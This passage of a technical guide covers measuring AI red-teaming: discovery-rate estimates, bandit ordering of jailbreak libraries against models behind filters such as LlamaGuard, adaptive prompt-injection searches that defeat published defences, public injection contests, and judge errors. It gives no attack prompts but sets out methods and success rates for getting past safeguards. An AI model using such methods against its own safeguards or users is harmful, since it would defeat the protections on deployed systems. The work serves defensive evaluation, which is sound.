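A tester can get almost any estimate of the chance of finding something new by changing the categories. If "complied" and "refused" are the only categories and both occur often, the estimate is zero. If every difference in wording counts as a new category, all 200 responses may be unique, which would make the estimate 100%. The company should therefore define its categories before the test and make them fine enough to separate failures that need different fixes.

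In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show how merging kinds hides gaps. They define *blind-spot mass* as the total probability of kinds seen fewer times than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one, it equals the chance that the next observation is of a new kind. A higher threshold also counts kinds for which there is too little evidence, which suits language models because a single response may not be typical. A merged kind has at least as many observations as either of the kinds it combines, so a coarse list cannot have a higher blind-spot mass than the finer list it came from.

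With a threshold of two, the Good–Turing estimate of blind-spot mass is (f1 + 2 × f2) / n. In the company's test that is (8 + 8) / 200, or 8%, with 4% for unseen kinds and 4% for kinds seen once. Pal and colleagues used a simpler calculation for their own results, taking each kind's share of the sample as its true probability. It gives unseen kinds a probability of zero and would put the company's figure at 4%.

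Even so, they found large gaps in data from wearable sensors and hospital records. When the categories were finely divided, about 95% of the probability in both datasets belonged to categories with fewer than five observations. The hospital sample had only 275 admissions, close to the size of the company's test. The data do not come from language models, but any set of a few hundred trials spread over many rare categories will have the same problem.

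### How feedback breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from a population that stays the same. A fuzzer with feedback violates this assumption by design, because each seed it adds changes which inputs it is likely to generate next. This effect is known as *adaptive bias*.

Suppose the company's fuzzer has spent 180 trials on variants of one role-play prompt, and four kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once. It then finds a promising new seed and runs 20 variants of it, which produce six more kinds that appear once. The pooled estimate is 10/200, or 5%. But if the fuzzer now uses each seed half the time, the chance of something new is closer to

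0.5 × 4/180 + 0.5 × 6/20 = 16%.

The pooled figure is too low because most of the trials in it come from a seed that the fuzzer has nearly exhausted.

Böhme's 2018 study found that the ordinary estimators worked fairly well even for a fuzzer with feedback. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that they substantially understated the remaining risk for "greybox" fuzzers, which use coverage feedback ("blackbox" fuzzers do not). An engineer who trusted the estimates might need to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk.

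The group proposed two types of correction. A *reset* estimator counts only the kinds seen once since the fuzzer added a recent seed, so that old trials have less influence. A *mean local* estimator keeps a separate count for each seed and averages the results, weighting each seed by how often the fuzzer picks it, as in the 16% calculation above.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects a different error, which occurs even without feedback. A single run of a program can reach many new parts of the code at once, because one part leads to the next. In the paper's example, the 100th run enters a long unexplored path and raises the number of code sections seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that count by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

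They instead count the runs that contain at least one such section. In the example there are three, so the estimate is 3%. The researchers also tested the method on real software, a font-reading program. After 24 hours of testing without feedback, 425 code sections had appeared exactly once, but in only 59 runs. The method therefore predicted that about 59 inputs would reach new code if the same number were run again, and 58 did. Across eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of the old one's.

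The same correction matters for agents, because one long transcript can contain several new behaviours. If five of the company's eight one-off behaviours occurred in the same transcript and the other three in separate ones, only four trials contain a one-off behaviour, and the estimate falls from 4% to 2%.

Feedback still causes large errors even with these corrections. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on the same eight programs with feedback switched on. The reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and by at least 100 on every program. The original mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70. Counting runs instead of code sections reduced that to about 33, though the error ranged from roughly twofold on one program to several hundredfold on others. Overestimating is the safer error, but an estimate 33 times too high is of little use for deciding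 how safe a system is.

Some researchers have suggested waiting until feedback no longer helps the fuzzer much, which they propose happens when the number of code sections seen once equals the number seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a plan to test this idea by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback, and by using artificial programs whose reachable code is known. If all kinds were equally common, the two numbers would become equal after about twice as many trials as there are kinds. With many rare kinds it can take much longer, so a 200-trial test may end before the numbers are equal.

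For now, the company would do better to keep some random trials separate from the fuzzer and apply the ordinary estimate only to those. That estimate would describe the population the trials came from, regardless of what the fuzzer had learned.

### Attacks that the fuzzer cannot generate

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can produce. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs to the image-reading program, 95 execution paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a discovery probability of less than one in a million. Böhme states that this and every other statistical claim about the program holds only for files that the fuzzer could create from its seeds and mutations.

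For a language model, this restriction can leave out most of the attack space. Suppose the company's fuzzer starts with English role-play prompts and can only reword, shorten or combine them. After enough trials, the discovery probability could fall below 0.1%. The assistant might still fail whenever a request is in one of two other languages or a web page contains hidden instructions. The fuzzer cannot generate those attacks, so they cannot affect its estimate. The tester has to add suitable seeds or mutations to include them, and the discovery probability may then rise sharply even though the assistant has not changed.

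## Ordering a fixed library of attacks with feedback

Unlike a fuzzer, which writes new attacks as it runs, a tester with a ready-made library only has to decide which attack to run next, and can use earlier results to do so. Suppose the company has 30 attacks and 40 harmful goals. That makes 1,200 attack-goal pairs, six times its budget of 200 trials.

Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Each attack is like a machine, and every trial tests the assistant while also giving the tester evidence of how often the attack works. The tester has to divide the trials between attacks that have worked so far (*exploitation*) and attacks with too few trials to judge (*exploration*). Spreading 200 trials evenly gives each attack six or seven, and an attack that works 30% of the time has a 12% chance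 of failing six times in a row. If the tester dropped every attack after one failure, that attack would have a 70% chance of being dropped after its first trial.

### Thompson sampling step by step

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, selects each attack with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one, given the results so far. For each attack, the tester keeps two numbers, α and β, which define a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. A success adds one to α and a failure adds one to β. The curve has mean α / (α + β) and narrows as the numbers grow.

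Before each trial, a program draws one random success rate from each attack's curve and runs the attack with the highest draw. An attack with few trials has a wide curve, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the program runs it again.

With no earlier data, every attack starts at α = β = 1, which makes all success rates equally plausible. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* starts from past success rates instead:

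α = 5 × past rate + 1

β = 5 × (1 − past rate) + 1

The past record then counts as much as five new trials. Suppose attack A succeeded 60% of the time on earlier models and attack B 20%. A starts at (4, 3), with a mean of 57%, and B at (2, 5), with a mean of 29%. If the tester runs one attack per goal, the first four goals might go like this:

| Goal | Draw for A | Draw for B | Attack run | Result | A afterwards | B afterwards |
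|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | A | Fails | (4, 4) | (2, 5) |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.22 | A | Fails | (4, 5) | (2, 5) |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | B | Succeeds | (4, 5) | (3, 5) |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.40 | A | Fails | (4, 6) | (3, 5) |

B's chance of getting the higher draw rises from 12% before the first goal to 45% after the fourth. A's head start is almost gone, but A stays in use in case its failures were bad luck.

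### Thirty attacks and five attempts per goal

The scheduling study compared four ways of ordering Jailbreak Foundry's 30 attacks on JailbreakBench's goals. Its record of past success came from tests without any added defence. The targets were GPT-5.2, Gemma-4-26B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The study made up to five attempts per goal and stopped at the first success. It fixed the order for each goal before the first attempt, so results affected only later goals.

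The first policy sorts the attacks by past success. In the second, the language model GPT-4o ranks them for each goal, using past success rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target. The third is Thompson sampling. The fourth starts from GPT-4o's ranking and moves attacks up or down according to their results on earlier goals.

The study also tested GPT-5.2 with three defences, added one at a time. Backtranslation uses the model's answer to infer what the prompt was really asking for. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. The table gives Success@5.

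| Policy on GPT-5.2 | No added defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success | 77% | 62% | 51% | 19% |
| Past success and GPT-4o's advice | 79% | 67% | 54% | 28% |
| Past success and feedback (Thompson sampling) | 77.6% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| All three | 79.8% | 67% | 55% | 34.6% |

Without an added defence, the four policies performed almost equally, and with only 100 goals, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Adding LlamaGuard made the past record misleading, as the attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten and the one in seventh place became the most successful. With LlamaGuard in place, advice and feedback together raised Success@5 from 19% to 34.6%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

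Feedback can also waste trials. On Gemma-4-26B, where past success predicted well which attacks would work, the first attempt succeeded on 59% of goals when the attacks were sorted by past success. With Thompson sampling it succeeded on 49.8%, because the random draws sometimes put a weaker attack first. Asking GPT-4o to rank the attacks can use more tokens than running them. On undefended GPT-5.2, ranking took about 12,000 tokens per goal and running the attacks took 2,400–3,500, although about 90% of the ranking's input was cached.

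The past record matters most when few attacks work. The study repeated the undefended tests without that record, so the first policy became a random order and Thompson sampling started with all attacks rated equally. The table again shows Success@5.

| Policy without past data | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83% | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4o's advice | 96% | 82% | 55% |
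| Feedback (Thompson sampling) | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| Advice and feedback | 97% | 82% | 61% |

On GPT-5.2, the same attacks and number of attempts gave a success rate of 19% in random order and 79.8% with the best policy. A company that published only the first figure would make the model look far more robust. Both figures can be correct, because the first describes an attacker who chooses attacks at random and the second describes one who knows what has worked before and learns from each goal. The study gives only one figure for random order, and another shuffle might have produced a rather different one.

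Order matters only because the attempts run out. If every goal got all 30 attacks, each policy would find the same breakable goals, apart from random variation in the model's answers. With five attempts in random order, the chance of breaking a goal depends on how many of the 30 attacks work on it:

| Attacks that work on the goal | Chance that a random five include one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 43% |
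| 10 | 89% |

A poor order therefore understates vulnerability most on well-defended systems, where few attacks work. It can also distort comparisons between defences. Success@5 was 19% both for undefended GPT-5.2 with attacks in random order and for GPT-5.2 behind LlamaGuard with attacks sorted by past success. Comparing those two results would suggest that LlamaGuard did nothing. LlamaGuard appears to cut Success@5 by 58 points when both tests use sorted attacks, but by 45 points when both use the combined policy, because part of the apparent protection in the sorted tests came from using an outdated list.

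The order of the goals also affects the results of a policy that learns. Across the study's five orderings of the same goals, Thompson sampling's Success@5 varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target and defence, while the combined policy's varied by no more than 2. A company that uses Thompson sampling should therefore shuffle its goals and avoid drawing strong conclusions from small differences between single runs.

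### Learning the order on another model

Two hundred trials may be too few to learn which attacks work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models. Its bandit algorithms learned by running one jailbreak on each of 9,036 harmful requests, then chose jailbreaks for 1,239 new requests. Thompson sampling, one of these algorithms, had an average success rate 37 percentage points higher than uniform random choice. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded 49% of the time, while a jailbreak that was among the strongest on other models succeeded only 6% of the time. The algorithms' success rates dropped sharply when they had to learn during the final test, without the earlier requests.

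Shukla and colleagues also considered a simpler plan, which tries all 70 jailbreaks on a small set of requests and keeps the one that succeeds most often. For the same number of trials, that set would contain 129 requests. On Llama-3.1-70B, they deliberately searched for a misleading order of requests and found one in which the jailbreak that did best on the first 129 succeeded only 5.1% of the time on the new requests. Thompson sampling reached 67.2% with the same order. If the tester shuffles the requests, a jailbreak this poor is very unlikely to beat 69 others over 129 requests, so the result supports shuffling more than it supports using bandits.

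More usefully for the company, a tester can do the learning on a cheaper model. Shukla and colleagues let a different bandit algorithm, EXP3, learn on Gemma 3 12B and then applied its preferences to the 27B version. It succeeded 87% of the time, two percentage points less than when it learned on the larger model itself. Orders learned from other models also did best in M3-Test. But preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded only 21% of the time on the commercial model Grok, so the company should learn on a model closely related to its own and keep adjusting the order using feedback from its own model.

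### Other choices and other kinds of feedback

Bandit methods differ in what they choose among and what they learn from. An early example, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), selects individual inputs from large pools of text. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) chooses among styles of attack. In *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model picks the attacks. Zymet and colleagues describe a fourth system, from the bank Capital One, in *Adaptive Instruction Composition*, the source of the figure of 8 trillion possible instructions. Help Net Security covers the same system in *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*.

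| System | What it chooses among | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian red teaming | Inputs in a fixed pool of up to a million | A classifier's score for how offensive the response is |
| Red-Bandit | Ten attack styles, each with its own trained prompt writer | A safety model's yes-or-no verdict on the response |
| AutoRedTeamer | Attacks and combinations from a growing library | Success rates, costs and results on similar past cases |
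| Adaptive Instruction Composition | Combinations of a harmful query and one or more tactics | A safety model's verdict on the attack and response |

The first and last systems in the table have far more options than they can try, so they predict the results of untried ones. Bayesian red teaming fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an input's score from the scores of similar inputs and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It favours inputs that could score highly and that differ from the successes already found. Because the score is graded, near misses also inform its predictions. Capital One's system trains a small neural network to predict success from the meaning of the query and the tactics. For each trial, it draws a random value for each of 500 random combinations, as in Thompson sampling, and runs the combination with the highest value.

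Red-Bandit has only ten attack styles to choose from and keeps a simple average for each. One version uses *ε-greedy*, which runs the style with the best average 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The other uses *UCB* (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the average of any style with few trials and runs the style with the highest total.

The styles a bandit chooses most often may not reliably reveal the target's weaknesses, although Ziakas and colleagues suggest that they do. In their own results for GPT-3.5-turbo, UCB most often chose historical scenarios (35% of attempts), while ε-greedy chose uncommon dialects 71% of the time and historical scenarios only 6%. The two versions also favoured different styles on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though both favoured hypothetical questions on Llama-3.1-8B. A rule that concentrates on the current leader can stay with a style that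 succeeded early by chance, so the company should measure each style's success rate separately before deciding what to fix.

AutoRedTeamer started with four attacks, and a second agent added eight more after reading research papers. In tests on 240 HarmBench prompts, it succeeded on 82% of them against Llama-3.1-70B and 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best of seven other methods reached 14% against Claude. The second agent had also used part of HarmBench to decide which new attacks to keep, which may have inflated the results. The four original attacks alone reached 75% against Llama-3.1-70B, so most of the success on that model did not depend on the additions.

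### What the success rates mean afterwards

As with fuzzing, the overall ASR moves towards the success rates of the attacks the bandit runs most often. If A works 40% of the time and B 20%, an even split gives an expected ASR of 30%. If the bandit runs A in 180 of the 200 trials, the expected ASR is 38%, although neither the attacks nor the assistant has changed.

The drift can be much larger with more options. In 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, Zymet and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 8.8% with random combinations, 15.5% with a bandit set to explore widely, and 45.0% with one set to concentrate on what worked. All three runs used the same pool of queries and tactics. Only the concentrated setting more than doubled the success rate of random combination, though Help Net Security attributes that gain to the system in general. The failure rate of BlenderBot-3B, an old chatbot,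 was 10.3% when Bayesian red teaming chose 20,000 inputs and 0.8% when they were drawn at random from the same pool.

The averages for individual attacks have the opposite problem. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give an example with only three trials. The tester runs A and B once each, then gives the third trial to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. With success rates of 40% and 20%, there are four possible starts:

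| First two trials | Probability | Third trial | Expected average for A | Expected average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 48% | A | 20% | 0% |
| Only A succeeds | 32% | A | 70% | 0% |
| Only B succeeds | 12% | B | 0% | 60% |
| Both succeed | 8% | A | 70% | 100% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the averages are 37.6% for A and 15.2% for B, both below the true rates. When B starts with a success and A fails, B gets another trial, which tends to pull its average back down towards 20%. When B starts with a failure, it gets no more trials that could raise its average from zero. Nie and colleagues prove that this underestimation happens with any policy that favours attacks with higher averages and meets one other mild condition, as many common bandit methods do. An attack that the tester abandoned early may therefore be more dangerous than its average suggests.

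Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for the size of the error:

bias = −Cov(average, number of trials) / expected number of trials.

The covariance, Cov, is positive when an attack tends to get more trials in the runs where its average is higher. For B, Cov is 0.0538 and the average number of trials is 1.12, so the bias is −4.8 points, as in the table.

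Shin and colleagues also show that stopping on a success pushes the average up. If the tester runs an attack until it first succeeds and then divides one success by the number of trials, the expected result for a true rate μ is

μ × ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ).

For B, this gives 40%, twice the true rate. Picking the attack with the best average also pushes that average up. An adaptive test can combine all three effects, so readers can't tell whether its averages are too low or too high without knowing how the tester chose the attacks, when the test stopped and which result the report singled out.

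Stopping at the first success for each goal also removes the results that later attacks would have had. Suppose attacks A and B both break the same 50 of 100 goals, and the tester always runs A first. B then runs only on the 50 goals that neither attack can break, so its measured ASR is 0% when its true rate is 50%. This is harmless if the company only wants to know how many goals the library can break. But if the company then blocks A and assumes that B is useless, B will still succeed on the same 50 goals.

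Stopping early also lowers the ASR over all trials, because hard goals take all five attempts while easy ones may take only one. In the scheduling study, trying attacks in order of past success worked on 77% of goals against undefended GPT-5.2, with an average of 2.6 attempts per goal, so about 30% of all trials succeeded (0.77 / 2.6). The first attempt alone succeeded on 36% of goals. All three percentages describe the same run, so anyone reporting an ASR has to specify whether it covers goals, first attempts or all trials.

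To learn how well B works, the company has to run it on a random sample of all the goals, including some that A has already broken. Reweighting can correct some adaptive results if the tester recorded each attack's chance of selection, but it can't correct these because B had no chance of running on the goals that A broke.

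## Searching for the strongest attack

A bandit algorithm can find the best attack in a library, but a determined attacker would keep rewriting that attack until it worked. Adversarial search imitates such an attacker. Unlike fuzzing, it usually pursues one harmful goal at a time and tries to get as close to that goal as possible.

### Search as optimisation

Automated red teaming is a search problem, which Lin and colleagues divide into a state space, a search goal and a search operation. Suppose the company wants to know whether hidden text in an uploaded file can make its assistant issue a refund. The current state is the hidden text, the search operation rewrites it, and a score measures how close the assistant came to issuing the refund. The budget limits how many rewrites can be tried.

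As in fuzzing, a graded score lets the attacker build on near misses. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) give an attack 0.4 points if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended and divide the other 0.6 among the details of the call. If the agent gets two of three numbers right, the attack scores 0.82, so the attacker knows the text needs only a small change. An attack counts as successful only if it scores above 0.99.

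*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most such attacks as the same loop: propose candidates, score them, select the best and update the method. The main versions differ in their requirements and cost.

*Gradient search* calculates how a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer. It needs the model's internal weights, which a company that rents a model from another developer doesn't have. One well-known method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to write a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient search unreliable for language models, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

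A *language model revising its attempts* can search for attacks using only the target's replies. In Nasr and colleagues' version, one model wrote the attacks, another rated each attempt from 1 to 10, and the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the target and its defence.

*Tree search* develops several attempts in parallel and drops the weakest. If the company keeps the five best prompts and has a model write four revisions of each, every round takes 20 queries, so ten rounds use up all 200 trials on a single goal. A dead end does less damage than in a single chain of revisions, but each line of attack gets fewer revisions.

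*People* need only the ordinary interface, along with time and a reason to try. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. (Training a model to attack is a further option, with costs of its own.)

### Defences that passed fixed tests

Nasr and colleagues used these methods against 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adapted attacks 96%.

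The table shows the share of 80 prompt-injection scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The fixed attack is a single published template, and the search could use up to 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
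| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack couldn't be used to compare defences on GPT-5 Mini because it never succeeded, even with no defence. Under search, Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate was 28 points lower with it than without. Nasr and colleagues ran one search per scenario and report high variance between searches, so the smaller differences may be noise. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

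Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may come from the number of attempts. A template that works 1% of the time has a 45% chance of failing in all 80 scenarios if it is run once in each, but it would succeed at least once in 44% of them if it were run 58 times in each. A fairer control would repeat the fixed template as many times as the search queries the target. The search needed a median of only 13 queries against undefended Gemini, so the number of attempts probably explains less of the gap there.

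Later studies found similar gaps. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt-injection defences, reports that an attack that revises its strategy succeeded more often than fixed attacks against nearly all the defences it tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones.

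Defences outside the model have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter that checked responses using ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to an agent's actions. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind reached only 2.6%. The researchers used one handwritten attack template on a small model, so a stronger search might still find attacks that get through.

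### What people find

As a group, people did better than the automated search in 2025. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people because it pools many people's attempts but gives the search a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

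The success rate per submission was far below 100% and is hard to interpret. On one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much more vulnerable. The contest rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so people who had found a working prompt had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, which would raise the rate.

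*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger public contest, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). But attackers succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini in all 37.

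These contest rates don't measure the chance that a real attack will work. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers often lack this information. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

In the contest, attacks that had broken Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks that break a robust model may therefore be more useful for testing other systems, but they take more attempts to find. Opus took about 200 attempts per success, compared with about 12 for Gemini.

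By autumn 2026, the contest's stored attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues take this as a sign that human red teaming may be close to saturation. However, the stored attacks are a fixed list, so the low rate doesn't show how often skilled people could succeed with new attacks on the same models.

### A lower bound on the worst case

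A confirmed success proves that a failure exists. It also gives a lower bound on the worst case. If s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, the worst case over all attacks in scope is

s* = the largest value of s(a).

The search can't find an attack with a higher success rate than s*, so if it finds one that truly works 30% of the time, s* is at least 30% and could be as high as 100%. A failed search doesn't put an upper limit on s*, because the search may have been too weak to find a stronger attack.

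*PISmith* (2026) shows how much an attack's success rate depends on the search method. Against a version of MetaSecAlign, the average one-shot success rate was 11% with tree search and 16% with a model revising its attempts, but 87% with a trained attacker. A company that used only the first two methods would have concluded that the model resisted most attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues found the same pattern with stronger attackers. Their search uses eight teams of two agents, which share notes and their best attempts and can make up to 320 queries in total. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries each. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at 320. If 100 random trials produced no successful attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be 3%. Here, that limit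 would have applied at most to the weaker attackers, while the strongest one succeeded in 34% of the scenarios.

The attacker also did better when it could save strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios. Starting with no stored strategies, Gemini 4 Argon failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 35% of scenarios after 150 queries. When it could save and reuse strategies, that figure fell to 5%.

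These tests ran without the defences that Google places around its models. The attacker's goals were also mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model's ability to recognise and refuse harmful actions gave it less protection. In a separate test, with Google's defences on and malicious goals, a different attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios, using up to 25 queries per scenario.

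### Image classifiers and pools of attacks

Researchers had already encountered the problem of weak searchers in work on image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make an error more likely.

Some defences only made this search harder. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Changing a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. But changing it to 0.46 still alters the classifier's input, and an image that fools the classifier may still exist. An attacker can get around the defence by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when calculating the gradient. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner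 warned that such "obfuscated gradients" give a false sense of security.

Nasr and colleagues write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke published defences of image classifiers. The training method that gave meaningful protection searched for new adversarial examples throughout training, and it protected only against the kinds of change included in that search.

One response is to combine several attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run a pool of attacks that each look for the smallest change to an image that fools the classifier. For each image, they keep the smallest change that any attack found. These results form the *attack frontier*, the strongest result the pool can produce.

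Running the whole pool is expensive, so they approximate the frontier with a greedy method. It begins with no queries and considers every possible increase in the number given to each attack. It then makes the increase with the largest value of

gain per query = improvement in closeness to the frontier / queries added.

It repeats this until the budget runs out or nothing helps. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 queries because more would rarely improve the result.

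The group worked out the allocations on 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. With 12,000 queries, the selected attacks scored at least 98% for closeness to the frontier on every new classifier. Across the full range of change sizes, the selected attacks matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, in 35 of 39 comparisons. At the single size that AutoAttack normally uses, they did so in 28 of 39.

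With this method, extra queries can only lower the estimate of robustness. If a new defence looks weaker after 4,000 queries than the current one does after 12,000, the tester can reject it without running the other 8,000.

The frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks. That pool contained only gradient attacks, so a defence that hides its gradients could look stronger than it is. The tester also has to run every attack on the training models first, and the query budget doesn't count those runs.

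The company could divide its queries the same way, using results from a similar model. If 50 more queries would achieve three more attack goals with its rewording search but six new ones with a tree search, the tree search should get those queries. But while a tester can check a classifier's label exactly, a language model's replies vary and the judge makes mistakes, so extra queries can also make the system look weaker than it is.

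### The luckiest attack

Suppose a search leaves the company with 20 attacks, each with a true success rate of 30%. The company runs each attack ten times and reports the highest success rate. On average, the best result is 5.8 successes in ten runs, so the company would report a rate of about 58%, nearly double the true one.

To avoid this, the company could run each attack eight times and keep the other 40 trials for the one that succeeds most often. Those 40 trials should produce about 12 successes, or 30%, with a standard error of 7 points. This estimates the chosen attack's success rate without the selection bias. If the attacks differ in strength, the chosen one may not be the strongest, so its true success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case.

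Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) warns that testing a predictive model on separate data doesn't remove the bias if the final estimate still comes from the model's predictions. The company should therefore run the winning attack again instead of reporting the rate that a bandit or other model predicts for it.

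Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest. Many failed even on the model they had originally broken, though at least half of those on Claude and GPT models worked again. A single success therefore proves that an attack can work, but not that an attacker could rely on it.

Rerunning the winning attack also doesn't show how often the search would find one that good. Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search from the start and reporting how the results vary.

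### Finding the judge's mistakes

A search improves whatever the score measures, which may not be real harm. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The attacker had to make the model produce a target phrase, and in one setup it could choose the phrase itself. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetition. The score rose, but the result wasn't useful evidence about the defence.

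A search can also exploit ordinary judging errors. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 replies are real successes, and the judge flags 90% of real successes and 2% of failures. It will flag about nine real successes and 200 failures, so a search that stops at the first flagged reply will find a real success only about 4% of the time. A search that keeps rewriting whatever the judge flags may produce more failures that the judge mistakes for successes.

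A second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm about eight of the nine real successes and only four of the 200 false ones, so about two-thirds of the replies that passed both judges would be real successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final evaluation than the one that guided the attack, and disclosing any overlap. Two of the attacks in their study shared a model with the final evaluation.

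In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined replies that a judge had already flagged and found that when all the other judges were wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%. The study also tracked several attacks as they searched and found no clear rise in how harmful people considered the replies. Even a judge that did well in Mu's tests may be less accurate on replies from a search optimized to satisfy a judge.

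Checking actions with code avoids some of these errors, since a program can verify whether the assistant issued the refund. For harmful text, people should read the winning replies. Nasr and colleagues manually verified all their attacks. The company should also collect several flagged replies for each goal, because the first may be a false alarm.

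## Collecting many different successful attacks

A search for the strongest attack can end with many versions of the same attack. A company that wants to fix its assistant would learn more from successful attacks that differ in technique and type of harm. *Quality-diversity search* collects these by keeping the best attack of each kind, even when another kind works far better.

### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

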